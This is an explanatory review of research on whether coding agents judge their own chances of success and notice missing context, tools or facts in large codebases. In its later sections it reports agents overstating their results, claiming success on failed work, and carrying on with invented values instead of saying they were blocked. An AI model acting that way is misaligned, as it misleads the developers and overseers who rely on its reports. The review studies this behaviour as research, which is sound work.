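# Coding agents as judges of the context and tools they lack in large codebases

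## What does a coding agent need, and what counts as knowing it?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent looks through the project, writes the change, runs the tests and reports back. The agent can read all the code in a small project before it starts, but in a large codebase it works from a small part. The change may depend on something outside that part, such as a file the agent never opened or an unwritten agreement between two teams. A programmer who is new to a codebase often notices that something is missing and looks for it. Whether coding agents do the same is a question about their self-assessment, which is an agent's judgement, stated in words or shown in its actions, of whether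 it has what the task requires.

Suppose a company keeps its software, including a login service, in one repository (a store of code together with its history) of 20,000 files. When a user signs in, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that proves who the user is and expires after fifteen minutes. It also issues a refresh token, which the user's app exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The same refresh token works for thirty days, so a thief who copies it can use it for up to thirty days. A developer tells a coding agent, "Make refresh tokens single-use." Each exchange should then cancel the old refresh token and issue a new one. The edit might take twenty lines.

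### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run commands. This software, called the harness, also supplies the model's tools and manages its input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing tool definitions, a description of the folders the agent may write to and its network access, any project instructions, and the developer's request. The model responds with either a tool call, which is a request to run an operation, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

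On the login task, the model might search for "refresh_token", read the most promising files, edit the code, and run the tests. If one test fails, the error message goes into the prompt and the model edits again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, perhaps "Refresh tokens are now single-use". This means only that the model has stopped calling tools. As Bolin points out, the closing message can also be a question to the user.

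The basic mechanism of a coding agent is simpler than the products built on it. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, documents a small research agent called Ark, whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. Valente also stresses that the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild and resend whatever the model should take into account. An agent's abilities therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares 35 releases of agent software while keeping the model constant, because a harness update can change which tools are available, how context is handled or when the loop stops.

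### Why the agent cannot simply read everything

A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, and its context window is the maximum amount of that text. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The model's own output counts towards the limit. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model in December 2026, with up to 128,000 for output, which leaves 922,000 for input.

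If the files in the invented repository average 150 lines, at ten tokens a line, the repository comes to 30 million tokens, more than thirty times what fits in the context window. A much larger window would remove the hard limit, but reading the whole repository once to make a twenty-line edit would cost 240 dollars at OpenAI's listed price of 8 dollars per million input tokens. Reading it all might not even help, because accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The company calls this effect context rot.

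The agent does not need most of the code either. Some evidence on how much it needs comes from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the original SWE-bench consists of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python repositories, and that the model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix and passes only if its change satisfies tests it does not see. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems that software engineers reviewed for fairness. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, which involve larger changes and include additional written requirements.

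*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) takes 1,136 of the more difficult tasks from these and similar collections and marks the code a developer must see to resolve each one. Experienced developers traced the dependencies outwards from the known fix, then tested each selection by having GPT-5 attempt the fix from that code alone. The marked code totals 4,548 files and 522,115 lines, or about four files and 460 lines per task. The average varies by language, from about 225 lines per task in Python to more than 900 in C. If the login change were typical, it would need roughly one line in 6,500 of the repository. The annotators started from a finished fix, but the agent must find those lines without one, by searching for names and following the results.

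### What the agent has at a given step

At any step, a fact is available to the agent if it is in the context or in the model's stored knowledge, which is what the model retains from training and can use without reading anything. Coherence debt is the number of facts an edit requires that are in neither place. Stored knowledge can be very specific. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified problem from the web framework Django in which the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, although the problem text never mentioned it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django. The model has no such stored knowledge of the invented company's private code. Its training data will have covered refresh tokens in general many times, but not this company's login service.

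An agent may no longer have the contents of a file it has read. Ark resends only the four most recent steps, together with a summary that lists the files read so far. A file opened at step three is gone by step nine, though its name remains on the list. Ark's standing instructions also discourage rereading a file unless the model still needs missing information, so the model has to judge from the file's name whether it still has the contents. Commercial harnesses handle long sessions by compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost this way. Files can also change on disk after the model reads them, in which case Claude Code adds a note to the context.

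### Five kinds of need

The most ordinary gap is code the agent has not read. In the login case, the agent finds the service and its tests but never opens a reporting job in a distant folder, though nothing prevents it from doing so. That job signs in once and reuses its refresh token for a month, so after the change it will fail at its second refresh. Valente saw a similar failure when testing Ark on ten small maintenance tasks. Asked to rename a function, the agent updated the definition and the visible test but missed other places that used the old name. The visible tests passed, but the hidden ones stopped with an import error. This was one run with a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, Valente had earlier noticed the model writing changes to files it had never read, and had added a rule against it to the prompt.

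Other knowledge was never written down. Suppose a partner company's payment kiosks have poor connections and resend a refresh request when they get no answer. Years ago the login team agreed to keep old tokens working for thirty seconds to accommodate the kiosks. The only trace in the code is an unexplained thirty-second delay when a user signs out. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and repeatedly heard that the reasons behind a design often exist only in developers' heads. One interviewee recovers such reasons by asking the original developer, but "the model has no way to ask". Interviewees also said that loading more of the repository does not solve the problem and can obscure what matters. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang observes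 that a senior engineer new to a large project reads documents and talks to people before writing any code, but a user would be taken aback if a coding agent began asking about partner teams.

More information can't make up for a missing tool or permission. If the login tests need a running copy of the token database, but the agent's commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment without network access, somebody has to grant the access. Ark, an extreme case, gives its model five tools and can run only one fixed test command, so a better model in the same harness couldn't start a database either.

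The request can also be unclear. "Single-use" leaves open what should happen when a cancelled token is used again. The service could refuse that one exchange, or it could treat the reuse as a sign of theft and sign the user out on every device. Either would fit the developer's wording. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, distinguishes ambiguity that nearby code and conventions can settle from true underspecification. If the service already signs users out everywhere after other suspicious events, the agent can find the answer in the repository. Otherwise, only the developer can decide.

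The last kind is a procedure the agent does not know. The login change needs a new column in a database table that live servers write to all day. Doing this safely takes several releases, in this order: adding the column, shipping code that fills it, converting the old rows, and only then shipping code that relies on it. An agent could have read every relevant file, have every permission and understand the request, and still put everything into one release. A missing procedure is harder to spot from inside the code than a missing file.

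Any of these gaps can lead to the same complaint, that users are losing their sessions, but each needs a different remedy, so it helps to distinguish them. The distinction also matters when interpreting benchmark scores. Deng and colleagues added requirements and interface names to their tasks to remove ambiguity, and had engineers prepare environments in which any agent could run the tests. Their benchmark therefore mostly excludes unclear requests and missing tools. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is chiefly evidence that agents have become better at finding and changing code. However, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the hidden tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt. An agent that noticed such an omission and stopped to ask would still have failed the task,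 since only a passing change counts.

### Four abilities

"Knowing what it lacks" covers at least four things an agent might be able to do, and they can come apart.

An agent can predict its chance of success without seeing any particular gap in what it knows. It might give the login change a 40% chance simply because changes to login code often go wrong. Detecting that something is missing takes more. The agent has to notice the unexplained thirty-second delay and realize that there must be a reason it doesn't know. To name what is missing, it would have to arrive at the question "Does any client resend a refresh request with the old token?" The agent can act on the gap by searching the project's history, asking the developer, or stopping before it does damage.

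Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. An agent can name a gap without acting on it, for example by writing "I assumed that no client reuses a refresh token" in its closing message, after it has already made the edit. An agent that runs the whole test suite out of habit may also catch the broken reporting job without ever having suspected that it existed. An experiment that counts only passing tests cannot separate these cases, and one that collects only a confidence figure measures only prediction.

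Acting also depends on what the harness permits. Ark's prompt instructs the model not to finish before it has enough information, so the model must assess whether it does. But it can only list files, read a file, search, run the tests, or finish by submitting a code change. It has no action for asking the user a question, and if it answers in free text instead, the harness prompts it to correct the format and aborts the run after a second failure. Claude Code includes a tool for asking the user questions. Some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed configure their agents to pause rather than guess when they find that required knowledge is missing. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, this practice received an effectiveness rating of 83.5%, but the rating reflects opinion and doesn't measure how often the agents pause at the right moment.

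### Calibration and discrimination

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to score, and an agent can be good at it in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities of success and actual success rates. For example, about 70% of the tasks to which a calibrated agent gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

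| | Stated on the 6 successes | Stated on the 4 failures | Average stated | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 95% each | 85% each | 91% | 60% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination. A manager could use its figures to plan for four failures in ten, but not to decide which four changes to inspect. Agent B is badly calibrated, since its figures would lead a manager to expect nine successes. But its discrimination is perfect because it gave every success a higher figure than every failure. A reviewer who checked every change below 90% would catch all four failures.

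A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent B scores 1 and Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Measures that mix the two properties can hide this difference. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Agent A gets 0.24 and Agent B gets 0.29, so Agent A looks like the better judge even though it cannot tell its good work from its bad.

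Agent B's fault is also easier to repair than Agent A's. With a record of past results, somebody could rescale Agent B's figures, reading 95% as near-certain success and 85% as near-certain failure. Rescaling can't help Agent A, because its figures don't distinguish the tasks it is likely to complete from the ones it is likely to fail. Even an agent with both properties could give the login change a well-founded 30% without knowing that it should ask about the kiosks.

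## Can an agent predict whether it will succeed?

Researchers studied a simpler version of this question before coding agents were common. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), or "probability that I know", which is the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the fraction it got right as the training target. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to match these targets.

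The largest model distinguished well between new trivia questions it would answer correctly and those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.864 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On Python problems, its AUROC was 0.687 after training on trivia alone and 0.881 when the training included Python problems. Calibration was often poor on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The estimates also depended on what information the model had. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chances of answering correctly at 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in its context, it raised the estimate to 78%, although nobody had trained it to take source material into account. Hints for mathematics problems had a similar effect, but incorrect hints partly fooled the models.

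Whether P(IK) measures self-knowledge is less clear, since a model could be learning which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models trained on different data. The first model's P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it could answer and 41% on questions that only the other could answer. The gap for the second model was about seven points. The estimates therefore contained a small amount of information specific to each model.

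Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to agents. Their measure is P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here I stands for the information available at the time of the estimate, such as the task description and the repository, a record of the work so far, or a finished patch (a proposed code change). P(IS) is harder to interpret than P(IK) because an agent can learn things while it works. At the start of the login task, an agent that hasn't read the reporting job could still have a high P(IS) if its searches are likely to find it. An agent that has all the information it needs may also have a low P(IS), because it is likely to write a bug.

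### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had three models attempt them: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent, running the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this estimator had the task description and could read the code and its history. During the work, it saw the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the patch in place in the repository. It could never run code. This is self-assessment only in a loose sense, because the estimator runs the same model as the first agent but did not do the task itself.

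| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, with a bug-finding prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The same, with a bug-finding prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

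After the work, the estimators predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%, respectively. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at 70% or above, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks.

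For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the estimator had strictly less information beforehand. This is surprising, but the differences are not statistically significant. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70), and Claude's two intervals overlap just as heavily. With 100 tasks, and only 22 successes for Gemini, the study is too small to establish that early estimates are better. It is also too small to rule out that most of the estimates were no better than guessing, since all four GPT and Claude intervals reach down to 0.50 or below. Seeing the finished patch did not detectably improve the estimates.

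Confidence fell during the work, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% to 17% over the three checkpoints, ending below the true success rate, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike, and Claude's fell slightly further on the runs that succeeded, by 46 points against 38. A harness that halted runs when confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

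One task asked the agent to expose a new dark-mode option in qutebrowser, an open-source web browser. The option belongs to QtWebEngine, the Chromium-based component that displays pages. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and wrote that the biggest risk was "knowing exact Chromium key/enum for classifier without external reference". The patch had to use an identifier that Chromium defines, and the agent had no documentation to look it up in, so the estimator had identified the specific fact the agent lacked. After the work, the estimator listed the patch's features, remarked that the "logic seems sound" and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

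The estimator still had no external reference when it gave 82%. The only change was that the patch now contained a plausible answer to the open question, much like the incorrect hints that partly misled Kadavath's models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a visible patch anchors the estimator on how reasonable the code looks. They do not trace the failure to a wrong identifier, so the case illustrates how a well-founded doubt can disappear but does not prove that this particular doubt was correct.

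### Asking for bugs

A different instruction might counteract any tendency to approve plausible patches. Kaddour and colleagues wrote a second after-work prompt that told the estimator to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a probability. Another failed patch, for a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, added one field to the list that the search code fetches. The ordinary estimator noted that the addition matched its neighbours and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding estimator followed the data further, saw that the function that assembles the output would still leave the field out, and gave 25%.

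The prompt lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model, at a little over twice the cost per task. But when estimates are far too high, an estimator can improve calibration either by finding real faults in the failing patches and lowering its estimates for those, or by lowering every estimate by the same amount.

The bug-finding prompt evidently lowered GPT's confidence on good and bad patches alike. Its estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so the gap between them barely changed and AUROC did not improve. The prompt seems to have given Claude and Gemini some real information. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, though neither difference is statistically significant. Rescaling the original estimates improved calibration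 more. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, the average calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

Consulting several models does not make the predictions reliable, because the models were usually wrong even when they all agreed. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

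### When the working model rates itself

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and after every tool call each model stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All ten were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Their estimates therefore became better at distinguishing the two at first, then worse than at the start as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

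The two studies used different models and benchmarks, which alone may explain why they disagree. They also gave the models different roles. Kaddour's estimator read a half-finished run from outside, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, while Barkan's models reported on work they were still doing. Neither study varied the role alone. In both, more evidence from the run did not reliably help. Only four of Barkan's ten models distinguished success from failure significantly better after finishing than after their first tool call.

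Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

Another of their experiments tested whether models become more cautious after failing. Each model received nine offers of paid coding work in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to do each task, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. By becoming more selective, Sonnet profited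 from its existing ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, though that ability did not improve.

All the models made approximately rational choices given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that those probabilities guide their actions. An overconfident agent told to stop when success is unlikely could therefore follow the instruction and still almost never stop.

### Confidence in unfamiliar code

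A private codebase is likely to contain conventions and tools that rarely appear in training data. The closest evidence on models' confidence with such unfamiliar material comes from rare programming languages. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models for this effect, which is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and rated their confidence. The weaker models overestimated themselves most, and overconfidence was greatest in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. The pattern was weaker when models wrote code.

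The paper leaves open whether the effect is merely statistical, though a statistical account would explain much of it. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every language and is right 85% of the time in Python and 40% in COBOL. It is most overconfident in the language it knows least, even if it is no worse at judging its own ability in COBOL than in Python. The paper's correlations also need caution, because it prints identical coefficients and p-values for the comparison across six models and the one across 37 languages, presumably by mistake. Even if the effect is merely statistical, users still can't tell from a model's stated confidence when it is working on something unfamiliar, because that confidence stays level while its competence falls.

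A model might have a better internal signal of success than the confidence it states. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) examined one candidate, the probabilities that models assign to each token as they write it. The study tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short Python problems. Across 17 measures of uncertainty during writing, the best AUROC for any combination of model and benchmark was 0.696. On one benchmark, CodeLlama assigned its tokens an average probability of 95.6% in programs that failed and 94.3% in programs that passed. None of the 10% of its programs with the highest confidence passed. This may be because each probability concerns only the next token, which can be predictable even when the program is wrong.

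Rescaling improved CodeLlama's Brier score on another benchmark from 0.459 to 0.248, but predicting the model's overall pass rate for every program would have done almost as well. The hypothetical Agent A in the earlier table has the same problem.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". One problem was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and OpenCoder, another of the four, confidently submitted code that tested for a sum of two squares. The other models also tended to produce a program, though the study gives examples rather than a rate. These are small models writing single functions without tools, so the results provide little direct evidence about agents that can search a repository and run tests.

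### Repeats on newer models

The closest replications on newer models each change part of Kaddour's design. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B read other models' finished runs and estimate the probability that each had succeeded. On 900 runs from the harder part of SWE-bench Verified, AUROC was 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.66 for Qwen, similar to the older figures. The average calibration error was about 20 points, compared with 37 to 66 for Kaddour's ordinary after-work estimates.

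This apparent improvement may only reflect the agents' 73% success rate. An estimator that always predicts 95% is off by only 22 points when agents succeed that often. On a set of business-software tasks, where the agents succeeded 39% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 58 points. Similarly, the best agents now pass about 80% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, so Gemini's old average estimate of 77%, made after the work, would be nearly right for them without any gain in self-knowledge.

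As a remedy, King and colleagues propose breaking "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, attaching evidence from the run to each, rating them separately and multiplying the results. Three claims at 90% each give an overall estimate of 73%. The method cut the calibration error to 16 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 for Qwen. AUROC rose to 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol but fell to 0.57 for Qwen, so much of the benefit again seems to come from lower estimates. The method also labels claims that the run never confirmed, which gives reviewers something to act on. A claim might be unconfirmed, for instance, because the agent gave up on the test suite when a dependency would not install.

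Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and collected yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. The agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Unlike Kaddour's estimators, they could run code and write tests, and they submitted each request when they believed it was complete. Depending on the model, 16% to 34% of the requests still failed hidden tests. Agents tended to submit once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed the mistake. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, also reviewed finished implementations without knowing who had written them, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time.

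Models vary widely in how often they report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines AppWorld, a set of tasks in which coding agents operate everyday apps. Among agents designed to signal completion explicitly, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success, and the rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

### What a success estimate leaves out

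Agents' results are more predictable than their own estimates suggest. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts success with an AUROC of 0.863. The model has an advantage over agents because it uses features of the reference fix, which no agent sees. Still, much of the outcome evidently depends on the task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports that repeated attempts at the same issue mostly end the same way, with a correlation between attempts of at least 0.71 in all four collections of runs. An estimator that could recognise hard tasks could therefore predict success fairly well before any work began, which is consistent with how well the early estimates held up in Kaddour's experiment.

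Training can partly teach an agent to predict whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded small Qwen2.5 agents for accurately predicting their own success in text games and web shopping. In live play on one of the games, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. It is unknown whether these results would carry over to large codebases.

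Even if an agent could reliably predict which tasks are hard, its predictions would not tell a team what to look for in a change. In the qutebrowser case, the remark about the Chromium identifier was the useful part of the first assessment, because a developer could have read it and looked the identifier up. Given only "45%", the developer could have checked the whole patch or declined to run the task.

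Even when an agent's estimate is accurate, the agent may have overlooked something important. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 open-source changes that each introduced a defect that a later change repaired. On average, eleven models completed the original task 60.7% of the time, but they completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. When the defect was described to them, they succeeded in 91.2% of cases. In one case, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises isolated Python environments, relying on a marker file that the package manager conda does not create. The change passed review, and users' test runs broke about three weeks later. An agent that predicted this change would pass its tests would have been correct, but its estimate would not have alerted a reviewer to the problem with conda.

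## What happens when a needed fact is missing?

Agents avoided the defect far more often when Patel and colleagues described it in advance, so a single piece of information can decide whether a change works. But describing a defect also hints at what to write. Removing one known fact and leaving the rest of the task unchanged is a cleaner test. In August 2026, researchers published a series of such experiments on coherence debt, the number of required facts that an agent lacks.

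### Counting the missing facts

For an edit e, the coherence debt is

D(e) = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts that must be right for the edit to work, R is the set of facts in the agent's context when it writes the edit, and K is the set of facts in the model's stored knowledge. The expression |C \ (R ∪ K)| is the number of facts in C that are in neither R nor K.

Suppose the edit that makes refresh tokens single-use depends on five facts:

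| Fact in C | In context (R) | In stored knowledge (K) |
|---|---|---|
| The function that cancels a token is called `revoke_token` | Yes | No |
| The database holds a scrambled copy of each token | Yes | No |
| Two simultaneous requests can both succeed unless the database checks and cancels the token in one step | No | Yes |
| The reporting job reuses one token for a month | No | No |
| The payment kiosks resend requests with the old token | No | No |

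R and K together cover three of the five facts, so the debt D(e) is 2. Opening the reporting job would reduce it to 1, and asking the developer about the kiosks could then reduce it to 0. Rereading the login service would leave it at 2.

The count gives every fact the same weight, although breaking the kiosks may harm the company far more than breaking a report. C also depends on how the agent solves the task, since another correct solution may need other facts. The count omits missing permissions. A debt of zero also doesn't guarantee success, because the agent can still write a bug, and two facts in its context can conflict. In the same series of experiments, for example, agents followed a written coding standard that working code contradicted.

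Nobody can calculate D(e) in an ordinary repository, because nobody has a complete list of C, and K is hidden inside the model. The researchers therefore built tasks whose required facts they chose themselves.

### Libraries that do not exist

The first tasks used invented software libraries, which no model could have seen in training. One was Kestrix, a Python library whose interface had supposedly changed. The model had to update old code, for example by replacing `strict = True` with `mode = 'strict'` and creating objects with `Foo.spawn()`. In the closed-book version, the model got a single prompt without these rules and had no tools to look them up. A sandbox also blocked the model's process from the folder that held the answers.

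None of the 154 closed-book attempts met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt included the exact rules and source code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

The zero is unsurprising, since nobody could guess `Foo.spawn()`, and mainly confirms that nothing had leaked. The second result is more useful because it shows that the models could make the changes and lacked only the facts. Recovery was not quite perfect, since average scores ranged from 9 to 12 across test conditions. The 300 attempts exclude Codex, which could not start under the final sandbox settings. With looser settings, it met all 12 requirements in only 12 of 24 attempts.

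Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *SE-Bench* by giving nonsense names to 268 functions from NumPy, a widely used Python numerical library, so that `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`. Without documentation, the small model Qwen3-8B solved none of the tasks in 64 tries at each. With the relevant documentation, it solved 85.3% of the tasks that needed one function and 70.5% of those that needed several. Many of the remaining failures came from the model writing nonexistent names such as `zwc.mean`, even though the documentation gave the correct ones. Those facts were covered under the definition of coherence debt, since they were in R, but the model's memory of the real library interfered with using them.

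### Renaming a library the models know

Another coherence-debt experiment tested stored knowledge more directly with Pydantic, a real Python library that checks whether data has the right form. Models had to update two web applications from Pydantic's first version to its second, again without documentation. They could do part of this from memory because Pydantic is popular. In 32 of 36 attempts, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests.

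The researchers then renamed the library and its main parts. Pydantic became "valirex", and its central class, `BaseModel`, became `RexBase`. The work was otherwise the same, but 66 of 70 attempts passed only 24 tests, the same 24 for models from seven families. Those tests covered ordinary application code, while the ones that failed depended on the renamed rules.

Models of different ability would normally fail in different places, but these failed in the same place, which suggests that the missing facts limited them. The structure of the tests may have exaggerated the agreement, because code with a wrong library name often fails to load, and one such error can disable a whole group of tests at once.

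Another 52 trials gave the agent the new names and varied how many of 19 names had changed. With five changed, the agent used the new name correctly 30% of the time and mostly used the old one instead. With ten changed, it was correct 18% of the time, and in 35% of cases it used both the old and new names in the same work. It also began to invent names that belonged to neither version. An agent could make the same mistakes with a company's modified version of a popular library, even if the documentation for that version is in its context.

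### Withholding facts one by one

To measure how much damage each missing fact does, the researchers built a task with eight independent parts. Each part had a secret number in one file, and three other files depended on that number. Four tests checked each part, for 32 in total. The researchers removed the number from some parts, either by deleting its file or by replacing the file's contents with filler of the same length, and ran six trials at each setting.

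| Facts withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

When a fact was missing, the agent failed exactly the four tests that depended on it, whichever way the researchers had removed the fact. The researchers hid the tests from the agent because the tests contained the expected numbers. They also chose the affected parts at random, because if the broken parts had all come first, an agent might have given up after two and never reached the intact ones.

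The straight line partly reflects the design, because the eight parts did not depend on one another and the agent could not guess the numbers. The experiment also shows that agents kept doing the intact parts correctly when others were impossible. In real projects, one mistake can spoil later work. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents able to complete most requests individually completed only about half of the chains of those requests, because later changes built on an unnoticed error. Telling the agent once that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that information did not.

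Extra effort did not make up for missing facts either. In a related experiment, the researchers tested five configurations, Codex and Claude Code with each of four Claude models, while withholding none, half or all of the facts. All five scored 100% with every fact available, 50% to 53% with half, and 0% with none. Yet even with every fact available, their use of input tokens differed by a factor of 12.5. Claude Haiku processed 5.7 million tokens, while Claude Opus processed 459,000.

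Placing a fact up to 200,000 characters away from the instruction that used it, rather than next to it, made no visible difference. In another test, agents were given sixteen rules once and followed them through as many as 96 later tasks. These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's warning about context rot, but most of the tasks were so easy that the models scored 100% throughout, so a small decline would not have shown. On a harder version that required arithmetic on the remembered number, one model, Qwen, succeeded only 8% to 19% of the time, again with no steady decline over distance. None of the trials lost a fact through compaction, so they also provide little evidence about very long sessions.

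### Do agents say that they are blocked?

When every required fact has been deleted, the agent should report that it cannot continue the work. The researchers searched each agent's closing message for a statement that it was blocked or a request for the missing value. They also checked whether the agent had created the missing file itself.

| Model and harness | Trials | Said it was blocked | Created the missing file | Carried on otherwise |
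|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 2 |
| Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 (25%) | 0 | 6 |
| Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 6 |

In 17 of 46 trials, agents reported that a needed fact was missing. Opus did so every time. It also passed every test in the related experiment when the facts were available, so it was not simply prone to refusing. GPT-5 carried on every time and produced wrong code.

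Six to eight trials per model are enough to distinguish the highest rates from the lowest, but not to distinguish similar rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 100% for Opus and from 0% to 37% for GPT-5. The difference between Opus and Fable could easily be due to chance. Only Haiku has a larger sample, a separate set of 96 trials, and it reported being blocked in 13.5% of them.

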